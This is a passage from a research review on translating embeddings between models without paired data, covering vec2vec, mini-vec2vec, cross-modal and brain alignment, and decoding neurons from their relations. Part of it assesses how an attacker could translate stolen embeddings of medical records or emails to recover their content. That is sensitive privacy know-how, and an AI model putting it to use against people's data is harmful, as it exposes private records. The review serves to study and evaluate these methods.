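The six directions between BERT models provide almost no evidence for translation. These models have nearly compatible coordinates, so comparing the untranslated vectors already found the correct passage at least 99% of the time. The other 14 directions are a better test. In those, optimal transport placed the correct passage at an average rank of about 2,660 to 3,890, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing. The average rank for vec2vec was never worse than 3.

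Cosine similarity, which Jha and colleagues also report, is much less informative. From GTE to GTR, vec2vec's translations had an average similarity of 0.75 to the correct vectors. Optimal transport reached 0.70 but almost never ranked the correct passage first. Even wrong answers score fairly high, partly because all of a model's vectors share a common component, which Dar puts at roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length.

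The method also worked between GTE and Qwen, a model 37 times larger whose vectors have 2,560 dimensions compared with GTE's 768. After 20 days of training, the correct passage ranked first among 1,024 candidates in 92% of cases in one direction and 88% in the other.

### Medical records, CLIP and smaller databases

Jha and colleagues applied the same translators, trained on search questions and Wikipedia answers, to 8,192 patient records. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%, but the perfect scores were all between GTE and Stella, where no translation was necessary. Between models with different backbones, the range was 1% to 60%. Even 1% is far better than chance, which is about 0.01%. But between GTE and E5, accuracy was 98% without translation and 54% with it, because the translator moved vectors that were already nearly in the right place. Presumably it had learned a map that fits encyclopedic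 text but not patient records. The same translators did much better on 800 tweets, with 53% to 100% correct.

Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, scored between 0% and 72%. CLIP to Granite worked best, and translation between CLIP and GTE failed in both directions. The researchers also embedded captions with Granite, translated the embeddings into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 images. The right image was among the first 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions directly.

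Translation accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With a million GTR embeddings but only 10,000 GTE embeddings, accuracy from GTE to GTR was about 1%. It rose to 81% with 50,000 GTE embeddings and 92% with 500,000, but did not improve further with a million. An attacker with a small stolen database would therefore learn little from vec2vec.

An attacker would also lack the list of 8,192 candidates, so Jha and colleagues tried to extract information from the translations directly. They compared each translated medical record with 2,673 disease descriptions. For translations between models with different backbones, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors and 76% to 100% when all the embeddings came from a single model. In another test, they fed translated embeddings of 50 company emails to a program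 that reconstructs text from embeddings. For some pairs of models, a language model used as a judge rated as many as 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original email. The details were often vague. For example, from a message about an expense report awaiting approval, the program produced a phrase about an upcoming expense statement.

### Which run counts?

Jha and colleagues removed parts of vec2vec one at a time and translated from GTE to GTR to find out which parts were necessary. Accuracy fell from 91% to zero when they removed the similarity loss, cycle-consistency, or the latent discriminators. It also fell to zero when they kept all the losses but didn't tune the training settings. They did not test removing reconstruction or the discriminators on the finished translations.

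These results are hard to interpret because complete versions of vec2vec also often fail. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different random starts on a pair with a shared backbone, and 14 reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data. On a pair with different backbones, only 3 of 15 did. GTE and GTR have different backbones, so a single failed run would be weak evidence that the missing part was essential. The paper's account of computing time lists 25 fully trained models, one for each reported setting, so each ablation may rest on a single run.

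The instability also affects the main results, for which Jha and colleagues kept the best of several random starts. They don't state how they chose it. In the appendix on random starts, they measured success by how often the correct passage ranked first, which requires known pairs. If they chose the final translators in the same way, they used paired data for selection, though not for training, and an attacker without pairs could not do the same. The published accuracies show that a good translation exists and that training without pairs sometimes finds it, but not that someone without pairs could recognise it.

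### mini-vec2vec

Dar suspected that the translation was close to linear, and that adversarial training was an unnecessarily difficult way to find it. His alternative, mini-vec2vec, combines methods from earlier sections:

1. Subtract each collection's average vector, and scale all vectors to length one.
2. Divide each collection separately into 20 clusters of nearby texts, and compute each cluster's centroid, or average position.
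3. Compute the cosine similarities among the centroids in each space, and search for the pairing of clusters that makes the two similarity matrices agree best. This is a quadratic assignment problem. The search improves a pairing by small changes, starts 30 times and keeps the best result.
4. Use the matched centroids as anchors, and describe every text by its similarities to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30 different clusterings and join the results, so that each text has a list of 600 similarities.
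6. For each text in the first space, find the 50 texts in the second with the most similar lists, and average their vectors. Treat this average as the text's counterpart, and fit a rotation to all such pairs with the Procrustes method.
7. Apply the map to a sample of texts, average each one's 50 nearest neighbours in the second space, and fit a new rotation. Average the old and new maps, and repeat up to 100 times. Finish with one similar correction based on 500 clusters.

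The clusters make up for the lack of shared texts. No passage in one collection has an exact counterpart in the other, but if both contain many passages about football and medicine, both should have clusters for these subjects. Matching 20 clusters also requires a much smaller search than matching thousands of texts. Some of the 30 matchings will be wrong, but their errors tend to differ, so the correct matchings outweigh them in the joined list.

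Dar repeated the main test with 60,000 passages in total. After he set aside 8,192 for evaluation, about 26,000 remained for each side, compared with a million in the original. In each of the 20 directions, the correct passage ranked first 96% to 100% of the time, averaged over three runs. Accuracy was 96% from E5 to GTR, compared with 82% for vec2vec, and also 96% from Stella to GTR, where vec2vec reached 100%. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card.

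The exception was the pair of GTR and GTE. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on a worse solution, which ranked the correct passage first about 90% of the time. Dar therefore used 30 clusters for this pair, which made the failures rarer, but some still occurred when translating from GTR to GTE. He could recognise them because he knew the right answers. Without those answers, a solution that is right 90% of the time might look no different from one that is right 98% of the time, and nobody would know to try more clusters.

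### Replications in 2026

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, compared both methods again, with 250,000 passages per side. They averaged over five random starts instead of keeping the best one. They also tested their own method, GeoWarP, which follows mini-vec2vec but has a better solver for matching the clusters and pairs texts one to one instead of averaging neighbours. The table gives the average rank of the correct passage among 8,192, where 1 is perfect:

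| From → to | vec2vec, original | vec2vec, repeated | mini-vec2vec, repeated | GeoWarP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella → GTE | 1.0 | 1,143 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTE → E5 | 5.2 | 2,345 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Granite → GTR | 1.2 | 3,335 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GTR → E5 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GTR → GTE | 2.3 | 4,333 | 20.6 | 1.1 |

The repeated vec2vec runs performed close to random for most pairs. Unlucky random starts can't fully explain this, because the runs also did badly between GTE and E5, whose vectors need no translation, and nearly all of the original runs on a same-backbone pair had succeeded. The smaller collections may have contributed, but differences in training settings seem at least as likely a cause, since the original method also failed without tuning. Either way, vec2vec is hard to reproduce, while the evidence for mini-vec2vec has held up. Mini-vec2vec again did poorly only from GTR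 to GTE, where its average rank was 20.6 and results varied widely between runs.

Schnaus and colleagues used the same two models to compare ways of finding a first rough match. Gromov-Wasserstein, run on a sample of 1,024 texts, did about as well as chance, and so did sorted similarities, which had worked for word translation. With Dar's cluster matching and no refinement, about 7% to 8% of the candidates were closer to the translation than the correct passage was, compared with almost none with the better solver. The relations were therefore distinctive enough to determine the translation, but the other methods had failed to find it. This probably also explains why the optimal-transport baselines did badly in the original test.

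In some experiments, high overlap between two clouds of vectors has indicated a good run without any pairs, so Schnaus and colleagues' claim that no such signal exists seems too strong. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) started from 50 random rotations of one cloud, adjusted each to overlap the other cloud as much as possible, and kept the one with the greatest overlap. They used this rotation to connect the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. The combined network recognised 96.6% of handwritten digits, compared with 96.8% for a rotation fitted to 1,024 known pairs. On a harder set with 100 classes of images, the figures were 31.2% and 34.5%.

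But both classifiers had the same design, and the researchers also describe false alignments in which the wrong parts of the clouds overlap. Their method often still needed anchors for CLIP and word embeddings. Choosing the best fit also fails when a false match fits better than the true one. In a test on single cells, Schnaus and colleagues found that a typical run separated four cell lines neatly but swapped two of them.

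No one can yet tell from unpaired data whether two embedding spaces are similar enough to attempt a translation. Schnaus and colleagues tried 14 pairings of data types, mostly scientific. Six did no better than chance, including galaxy images with galaxy spectra and mass spectra with molecules. CKA, a measure of how similar two spaces are, accounted for 69% of the variation in success, and all six had a CKA of 0.25 or less. But computing CKA requires paired data. Translating between two text models is one of the easiest cases. When *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) compared methods on images and captions, vec2vec failed in all 105 runs and mini-vec2vec in 102, while a new method that pools many models failed in none.

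### From translated texts to named concepts

In all of these text experiments, the two training collections came from the same dataset and were in the same language. The tweets and medical records were used only for testing. None of the experiments trained a translator on, say, embeddings of medical records from one model and of Wikipedia passages from the other, which is closer to what an attacker would face. Translation might fail in that case, since Søgaard and colleagues found that English and Spanish word embeddings stopped matching when the two languages' training texts were of different kinds. Clusters can guide the matching only if both collections cover roughly the same subjects in roughly the same proportions.

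Within that setting, the results are good evidence for part of the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, namely that text models with different backbones share enough structure for their embeddings to be translated without paired examples. The evidence for a universal space is weaker. vec2vec learns a new latent space for each pair of models, and mini-vec2vec doesn't need one because a nearly rigid map takes one model's embeddings directly to the other's. A stricter test would place many models in one common space. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) does something similar with brain responses, using one rotation per person, and presents the result as consistent with the strong hypothesis.

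Retrieving a passage is also easier than identifying a concept inside a network. An embedding summarises a whole passage, which usually involves many concepts, and a translation can get several of them slightly wrong and still rank the right passage first. It only has to be closer to that passage than to 8,191 others, most of which are about something else. This may partly explain the poor results on medical records, which resemble one another far more than random Wikipedia passages do.

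A feature is a single direction in a network's activity. A rotation between two models maps every direction in one to a direction in the other, so it could in principle transfer a feature's label from a well-understood model to an unfamiliar one. But a rotation fitted to whole clouds of text embeddings depends mostly on the directions in which the embeddings vary most. A concept that rarely comes up in the texts hardly affects the fit, so its direction could be badly wrong without much loss of retrieval accuracy. The rotation also gives a direction for a feature that has no counterpart in the other model.

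The models in these tests also had the advantage of being trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, which makes relations between texts unusually informative. The inner layers of a language model have no such training objective. Narayanaswamy and colleagues show that translation between inner layers can work, but only for small image classifiers of the same design.

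## Can concepts be matched across images, language, people and brains?

The main experiments above all used embeddings of text. Pictures, people's judgements and brain activity are harder to match, so most researchers working with them have tried only to match a small set of shared items, such as ten kinds of object or 93 colours, rather than attempting translation.

### Ten classes of pictures

In 2025, Schnaus and colleagues matched class averages from 32 vision models with those from 27 language models. The text for each class was several phrases containing its name. Two of their image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, cover the same ten classes. With only ten classes, a computer can score every way of pairing them, so a wrong answer can't be due to an incomplete search. They used the Gromov-Wasserstein mismatch as the score and repeated each test 20 times, using a different random half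 of the images each time.

A random pairing gets one class in ten right on average, and most vision models did better. The best results came from DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on pictures without captions or labels. The best DINOv2 model matched 80% of the CIFAR-10 classes with the language model MPNet, and DINOv2 matched all ten CINIC-10 classes with a version of RoBERTa, another language model. These results are more convincing than the same results from CLIP would have been, because CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions.

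The table shows the percentage of classes that the best-fitting pairing matched correctly for the three vision models Schnaus and colleagues examined most closely. DeiT was trained on images with class labels.

| Vision model | CIFAR-10, MPNet | CIFAR-10, RoBERTa | CINIC-10, MPNet | CINIC-10, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.5 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| CLIP | 20.5 | 47 | 50 | 80 |
| DeiT | 28.5 | 59 | 10 | 40 |

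Wherever the figure is below 100, a wrong pairing fit better than the correct one in at least some runs. The worst case was DeiT with MPNet on CINIC-10, where the best-fitting pairing got only one class right. An approximate search method found a pairing with a slightly worse fit (a mismatch of 0.30 instead of 0.27) that was 68% right, but without the labels there would have been no reason to prefer it.

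The mismatch doesn't show which models to trust, either. Of the twelve combinations in the table, the three with the highest mismatch got 69.5%, 79% and 100% of the classes right, while the one with the lowest got 50%. So the search used no pairs, but Schnaus and colleagues needed the true classes to find out that DINOv2 and RoBERTa were a good combination. They also used accuracy to choose the Gromov-Wasserstein mismatch over CKA and neighbour overlap, though this choice mattered less because the three measures differed by only about ten percentage points.

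### How much depends on the search

With DINOv2 and RoBERTa on CIFAR-10, the best-fitting pairing is completely correct, so this case is a good test of search methods. Schnaus and colleagues' solver found that pairing in every run, as did Gurobi, a commercial program. MPOpt, a solver from computer vision, found it in 90% of runs. Two approximate methods, standard entropic Gromov-Wasserstein and FAQ, never found it and got 34% and 38% of the classes right, respectively.

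FAQ found a pairing with a mismatch of 0.55, compared with an average of 1.81 for random pairings and 0.32 for the best one, so it closed about 85% of the gap between random and best. A pairing can fit nearly as well as the best one and still get most of the names wrong. This is a reason to be careful with negative results from approximate solvers, which are the only option for large sets. The new solver could prove that it had found the best pairing for sets of up to 40 classes, but at 100 classes the mismatch of its best pairing was still well above its lower bound.

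In all these tests, someone had sorted the pictures into classes before averaging them. Schnaus and colleagues also tried the matching without this step. They used a standard clustering method to divide the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten groups, matched the centres of the groups to the ten class names, and gave every picture the name of its group. With DINOv2 and RoBERTa, this labelled 51% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Other pairs of models scored 27% to 45%. For DeiT and RoBERTa, which scored 45%, giving the same groups their correct names would have raised the figure to 85%, so most of the errors came from the matching rather than the clustering. The method requires no labelled pictures, but it does require the number of classes and their names.

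### Do more concepts make matching easier?

For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used two collections with 100 classes each. They searched for subsets of 10, 20, 30 and more classes in which the vision and language similarities agreed best under the correct pairing, then tried to match the classes in each subset without being given that pairing. Accuracy was high mostly for subsets with fewer than 40 classes, and fell as the subsets grew.

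Using the true pairing to choose the subsets is a serious weakness. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten classes out of 100 but only 3.6 million ways to pair ten classes with ten names, so even if two models agreed no better than chance, the correct pairing would probably fit best for some sets of ten. Beyond about 23 classes, there are more possible pairings than subsets, so selection alone is a less likely explanation for the successes between about 23 and 40 classes. Those results still show only that some sets of classes can be matched, and someone without the true pairs could not have found those sets. The ten-class results are better evidence because nobody chose those classes for their agreement.

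*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) found that larger sets of concepts are easier to match in one respect, because how well a pairing preserves the similarities between concepts is a better guide to its accuracy. Roads and Love built one set of embeddings from text, one from the labels on about nine million photographs, and one from the labels on two million short sound clips. In the last two, concepts are close together if their labels often occur in the same photograph or clip. For each possible number of correct pairs, they generated up to 10,000 pairings and measured how well each one preserved the order of the similarities. For text and images, the rank correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

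This is compatible with the falling accuracy that Schnaus and colleagues found. Ten concepts have only 45 pairwise similarities, while 300 have 44,850. Chance therefore matters less in the larger set, and a mostly correct pairing nearly always fits better than a mostly wrong one. But the completely correct pairing may still not fit best. Roads and Love call a wrong pairing "misleading" if it fits better than the correct one. Their measure of alignment strength is 1 if no wrong pairing is misleading and 0 if all are. With 59 concepts, it averaged 0.945 for text and images, so even a perfect search would have made some mistakes.

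Roads and Love generated the candidate pairings from the correct one rather than running a search, which let them include nearly correct pairings that a search might never reach. Their results are about how much information the similarities contain. They left finding the right pairing to later work.

They also found two ways to strengthen the alignment of small sets. Adding sounds to text and images raised the alignment strength for ten concepts from 0.50 to 0.61, because a pairing then had to fit three structures. With 59 concepts the gain was only about 0.01. Choosing the words that children learn earliest raised the strength for the smallest sets from 0.53 to 0.65. Roads and Love suggest two possible explanations, which the data fit but don't test. Children may learn some words early because those words are easy to align with what they see, or parents may favour such words without realising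 it.

A close link between fit and accuracy can arise without learned concepts. In the shuffling test of Schnaus and colleagues, agreement between images and text also fell steadily with more shuffling when the vision network had random weights, and even when they used raw pixels instead of a network. The agreement was weaker than for trained networks. They attribute the effect to the colours in the pictures. Photographs of animals, for example, often have green backgrounds, and an untrained network preserves this similarity because it roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. Some of the structure that trained vision models share with language may therefore be present in the pixels.

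### Matching 93 colours

Colours are a hard test because they shade into one another and have few clear groups. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness to rate how different two colours looked, using pairs drawn from 93 colours. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled ratings across people. They drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision, estimated a table of distances for each group, and matched the tables with the entropic Gromov-Wasserstein method. They ran the method 200 times with different starting points and settings and kept the solution with the lowest mismatch.

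Over 20 such draws, the method matched an average of 51% of the colours correctly, compared with 1.1% by chance. The correct match was among the top three candidates for 83% of the colours and the top five for 94%. The method could not match colour-blind groups with typical ones.

Kawakita and colleagues used the colour labels only to score the result, so no known pairs affected the search or the choice of solution. But pooling the ratings within a group assumes that a given colour has the same place in every member's structure, which is close to what the study set out to test. If a few people's colours were arranged differently, the group average would hide it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare individuals. (They also point out that matching structures would not prove that two people have the same experience of red.)

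An earlier study used the same 93 colours and the same ratings. In it, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models from OpenAI. They gave the models each colour as a hex code, the six-character code that web designers use, and asked for a dissimilarity rating from 0 to 7. They also tested two standard colour spaces. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, while LAB aims to reflect how different colours look to people. The table compares each of these with the average ratings of people with typical colour vision:

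| | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5 |

LAB correlated with human judgements almost as well as GPT-4 did, but matching LAB's colours to those in the human judgements worked little better than chance. This is probably because hues form a rough circle, which looks almost the same when rotated or reflected. Small irregularities therefore decide which pairing fits best, and LAB's may differ from those in the human judgements. The search may also have missed the best pairing. Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times for each comparison, but 93 colours are far more than the 40 classes for which Schnaus and colleagues could prove that they had found the best pairing.

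People probably matched GPT-4 better than they matched one another because of the amount of data. A group of 128 people supplied at most about five ratings per pair of colours, while the whole group of 426 supplied up to 16. The 51% for two groups of people is therefore a low estimate of how well their structures would match with more ratings. Scarce data also can't fully explain the failure for colour-blind people, since the 257 of them supplied up to nine or ten ratings per pair, more than the groups that reached 51%.

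The GPT-4 result is about the model's answers, not its internal states. A model trained on large amounts of human writing could learn to predict how people rate colours without representing colours internally as people do. Kawakita and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to GPT-4's embeddings. They could rule out that it was simply computing distances in RGB or LAB, since neither set of distances matched.

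### Matching brains

In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to electrode recordings from mice shown 118 natural scenes. They divided the mice into two groups and pooled the recordings within each group. For each group, they tabulated how differently each brain area responded to the two scenes in every pair. They then matched the two groups' tables for each area, and repeated this for ten random divisions of the mice.

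In the six areas of visual cortex tested, the method correctly matched between 47% and 100% of the scenes, compared with 0.85% by chance. In the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, it matched only 2.8%, although the two tables had a correlation of about 0.4. In the hippocampus, where the tables were uncorrelated, it matched 0.8%.

The structure of the same scenes varied across brain areas. When the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, was compared across groups, 94% of scenes matched, but only 0% to 3% matched when it was compared with any other area. Some pairs of higher visual areas matched each other for more than half of the scenes. Takeda and colleagues also analysed human brain scans and again found that higher visual areas matched one another but not the lower ones. This suggests that the choice of layer in an artificial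 network could determine whether a match succeeds.

As with the colours, the researchers needed labels to pool the data, because they had to know which responses from different mice belonged to the same scene. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* skips this step and matches individual people. It also doesn't assume that the two datasets being matched contain the same items. The data come from eight people who each saw up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times, while a scanner recorded activity at about 85,000 points in the visual parts of the brain.

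The method has four steps:

1. For each person separately, train an encoder that reduces a scan to 128 numbers, so that repeated viewings of the same photograph give similar results. This uses only photographs that nobody else saw.
2. For every two people, find a rotation from one person's space to the other's with Dar's mini-vec2vec, which matches clusters first and then refines the map. Do this from ten random starts.
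3. Choose one of the ten rotations for each pair of people so that indirect routes agree with direct ones as closely as possible. Translating from person 1 to 2 and then to 3 should give the same result as translating from 1 to 3.
4. Replace all the pairwise rotations with one rotation per person into a common space.

The researchers tested the result on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that they had kept out of the training. They translated one person's response to a photograph and checked whether the other person's response to the same photograph was the nearest of the 515:

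| Method | Correct photograph ranked first (%) |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.7 |
| Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein | 46.5 |
| Pairwise rotations, no known pairs | 78 |
| One rotation per person, no known pairs | 82 |
| Rotation fitted to up to 485 known pairs | 88 |

The Gromov-Wasserstein method had an easier task, because it received both people's responses to the same 515 photographs and only had to pair them. The rotations did much better even though they came from photographs the two people did not share.

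The third step partly addresses a problem with translating text embeddings, where nobody could tell a good run from a bad one without known pairs. With eight people, the rotations can be checked against one another, and the selection used only the rotations. When the researchers repeated the selection 100 times on the same candidates, the accuracy hardly changed. Wee and colleagues had proved that a third copy can help in a similar way with random point clouds. But the check would miss an error if the rotations to and from one person were all wrong in the same way, because every indirect route would still agree with the direct one.

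This is the strongest evidence that brains can be matched without known pairs, but the researchers acknowledge its limits. All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may have made the spaces more alike than the brains are. The scans were also of unusually high quality, and the study covers only responses to natural photographs.

Brains were much easier to match with one another than with artificial networks. Even with known pairs, a rotation from the best of four models to a person's brain responses ranked the correct photograph first only 29% of the time, and a more flexible linear map reached 51%. Blind matching between a model and a brain would probably do worse. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to measure the overall resemblance between language models and brain scans of people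 reading 243 sentences, but did not check which sentence was paired with which.

### Which items get confused?

Most methods confuse similar concepts. Roads and Love investigated why by starting with the correct pairing and swapping two concepts at a time. Swapping two from the same group, such as pear and apple, worsened the fit by an average of 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for two from different groups, such as pear and violin.

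The successful matches fit this pattern. For groups of people with typical colour vision, the correct colour was usually among the top few candidates even when it wasn't first. GPT-3.5 matched few colours exactly but tended to match each colour with a similar one. Between brains, the correct photograph ranked first in 82% of cases, second or third in another 10%, and outside the top ten in fewer than 3%. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* reports that people's visual judgements and verbal descriptions matched by broad category but not item by item.

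Symmetry can cause a different mistake, which Takeda and colleagues describe as a "shifted" mapping. Every item has a single clear partner, but always the wrong one, as when the match rotates a circle of colours. Such a match can look as precise as a correct one. With the colours in LAB, the match failed so badly that the method did not even place similar colours near each other.

How easily a concept can be aligned also depends on the other concepts in the set. Roads and Love give the example of "toothbrush", which is not always easy to align but becomes distinctive among other words that children learn early.

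Nearly all the items in these studies were things people can see or hear. Schnaus and colleagues think image and text models are highly unlikely to agree without supervision on abstract concepts that appear in only one of the two. For such concepts, another language model would be a more promising reference than a vision model.

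## Can a neuron's content be read from its relations to other neurons?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers matched items such as photographs, colours and passages of text, each represented by a pattern of activity across many neurons. The items can also be individual neurons. We can measure how similar two neurons' connection weights are, or how closely their activity rises and falls together, and put the results for all pairs in a table. If relations determine content, this table should reveal what each neuron stands for, such as a handwritten digit or the angle of a line.

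### Shuffled output neurons

Lässig's digit networks had 784 input neurons (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and ten output neurons, one for each digit. The study used 1,000 networks with ordinary training, 1,000 trained with dropout of 20% of the hidden neurons, and 1,000 untrained networks as a control. Each output neuron's 50 incoming weights form a vector. Lässig shuffled the ten output neurons and kept only the 45 cosine similarities between their vectors.

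Lässig then tried to recover the digits in two ways. The first was the matching described earlier, which tries every order of a test network's neurons and keeps the one that best fits the average table of five labelled networks. The second used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Lässig trained it on the tables of 800 labelled networks to identify the digit of one chosen neuron, then tested it on 200 other networks. The transformer receives no information about the order of the neurons, so it can't use their original positions.

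The table shows the percentage of neurons for which each method gave the right digit. Guessing would give 10%.

| Training of the digit networks | Matching | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 38 | about 25 |
| Dropout | 100 | about 75 |

The transformer did worse than matching, although it had far more labelled networks to learn from. This is probably because matching labels all the neurons together and must use each digit once, while the transformer names one neuron at a time.

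Lässig tested matching on only ten networks of each kind. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The 38% for ordinary networks is even less certain. Its standard deviation between networks was 44 percentage points, so matching tended to get either most of a network's neurons right or almost none. Both methods also need labelled networks that learned the same task from the same images, so neither can tell which digit a neuron represents from a single network.

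However, the reference network can have a different design from the test network. Lässig compared networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, two of 25, and one of 100, and matching worked well for all nine combinations of reference and test design.

### How many relations does it take?

The transformer relied on the whole table. Its accuracy dropped substantially when Lässig hid the similarities among the other nine neurons and left only the chosen neuron's similarities to them. Those remaining similarities might show that the chosen neuron has one close neighbour, for example, but not whether that neighbour is close to any other neuron.

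Lässig also gave the transformer tables with fewer neurons. With two neurons there is only one similarity, which is the same for both, so accuracy was 50%, the chance level. It was 79% with five neurons and 74% with all ten. Lässig concludes that richer structures leave less ambiguity, because accuracy was 7.4 times chance with ten neurons but only 4 times chance with five. This comparison favours larger sets, because even a perfect decoder could only reach 5 times chance with five neurons.

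Lässig's normalised score from earlier, which he calls the ambiguity reduction score, allows a fairer comparison. He estimates it from accuracy with a standard result called Fano's inequality. If a decoder chooses among $K$ equally likely answers and is right with probability $A$, then

$$\text{score} \ge 1 - \frac{h(1-A) + (1-A)\log_2(K-1)}{\log_2 K},$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. For matching, this gives 1 for dropout networks and 0.12 for ordinary ones. Applied to the transformer's results, the formula gives 0.50 for both five and ten neurons. The larger table did provide more information, at least 1.7 bits compared with 1.2, but there was also more to find out. It removed about the same share of the ambiguity.

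### Why did dropout help?

Matching works only if each of the ten neurons has a different pattern of relations to the others, and these patterns are similar across networks. Lässig suggests that dropout prevents a network from relying on any single hidden neuron, so digits that look alike have to share features and end up with similar weights. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. In a separate comparison, output neurons tended to be easier to decode under the kinds of training that made their nearest neighbours more consistent across networks.

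The length of training may matter too. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied image classifiers that kept training long after they had learned to classify nearly all their training images correctly. The output neurons' weight vectors approached equal lengths, and the cosine between any two approached $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. If they reached that limit with ten digits, every similarity in the table would be about −0.11. Every order of the neurons would then fit equally well, so matching could not tell which neuron stood for which digit.

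Papyan and colleagues observed this trend in three network designs and seven image datasets, including the digits that Lässig used. They trained without dropout for 350 passes through most of the datasets, compared with Lässig's two. With longer training, the digit networks might therefore lose the differences that identify their neurons. They might even become more accurate at the same time, as Papyan and colleagues' networks did on new images. But real networks only approach perfect symmetry, and the small differences that remain could be consistent enough to match.

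### The position of a pixel

Lässig also tried to decode the 784 input neurons. They have far too many possible orderings to try them all, so Lässig trained a transformer to predict each pixel's distance from the centre of the image, using the similarities among the input neurons' outgoing weights. Its predictions explained 84% of the variation in distance for ordinary networks, 70% for dropout networks and none for untrained ones. Dropout therefore made input neurons harder to decode, although it made output neurons easier, and Lässig does not settle why.

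Distance from the centre is a convenient target because rotating or reflecting the image doesn't change it, so a decoder can predict it without distinguishing left from right. The decoder might also use a shortcut, recognising border pixels by weights that have stayed close to random. The digits in this dataset are in the middle of the image, so the pixels near the border are blank in nearly every picture and training provides little signal for their weights. Repeating the test with only the central pixels would show how much this matters.

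The ambiguity reduction scores for pixel position (0.65 for ordinary networks and 0.42 for dropout networks) aren't comparable with those for digits because they come from a different formula, $\log_2[1/(1-R^2)]/\log_2(2\pi e)$, where $R^2$ is the share of variation explained. This score exceeds 1 whenever $R^2$ exceeds 0.94, so it can't be a share of the ambiguity.

### From place cells to visual cortex

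Neuroscientists had already recovered some of what neurons represent from activity alone. Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, simulated place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Knowing only which cells fired together, and not where each one fired, they worked out how many holes the environment had and the relative distances between places in it. They assumed that each cell responded to a compact area and that these areas were roughly similar in size.

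Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach to recordings from mice in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*. The activity of cells that track head direction formed a ring, and the activity moved around the ring as the mouse turned its head. But the ring could be rotated or reflected without changing its structure, so the structure didn't show which point was north or which way was clockwise. The ring had a similar shape in different mice, so Rubin and colleagues could use one mouse's known directions to decode another's.

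Lässig tested in mouse visual cortex whether relations among neurons can also determine the absolute direction. Many neurons in this region respond most to lines or stripes at a particular angle, their preferred orientation. The data came from MICrONS, a project that recorded 12,894 neurons in about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain while the mouse watched movies. Lässig repeatedly drew 512 neurons, calculated the correlation between each pair's responses to the same clips, and discarded the movie. Lässig then trained a transformer on half of the neurons, using their known orientations as targets, and had it predict the orientations of the other half from their correlations alone.

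Orientations repeat every 180°, so the largest possible error is 90° and random guesses are off by 45° on average. Always guessing the single best angle gives a mean error of 41°. The decoder's mean error was 25°, compared with 20° for a simple decoder that was also given the moment of the movie each response belonged to. The correlation-based decoder therefore improved on the constant guess by about three-quarters as much as the simple decoder did.

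Most of this success came from telling horizontal from vertical. In 79% of cases, the decoder correctly identified which of the two was closer to a neuron's preferred orientation, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. Its mean error was 19° for neurons that preferred angles within 15° of horizontal or vertical. For neurons that preferred angles near the diagonals, the error was 36° to 39°, not much better than guessing.

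### What tells horizontal from vertical?

Suppose we sort neurons into four classes by preferred orientation and find these average correlations (the numbers are invented):

| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| **45°** | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| **90°** | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **135°** | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Every correlation in the table depends only on the angle between the two classes. Such a table is called circulant, and it has the same symmetries as evenly spaced points on a circle, so any class could be 0°. If we raise the correlation among the 90° neurons from 0.10 to 0.18, that class stands out, and the class least like it must be 0°. But 45° and 135° still have identical relations to everything else, so we can't tell them apart.

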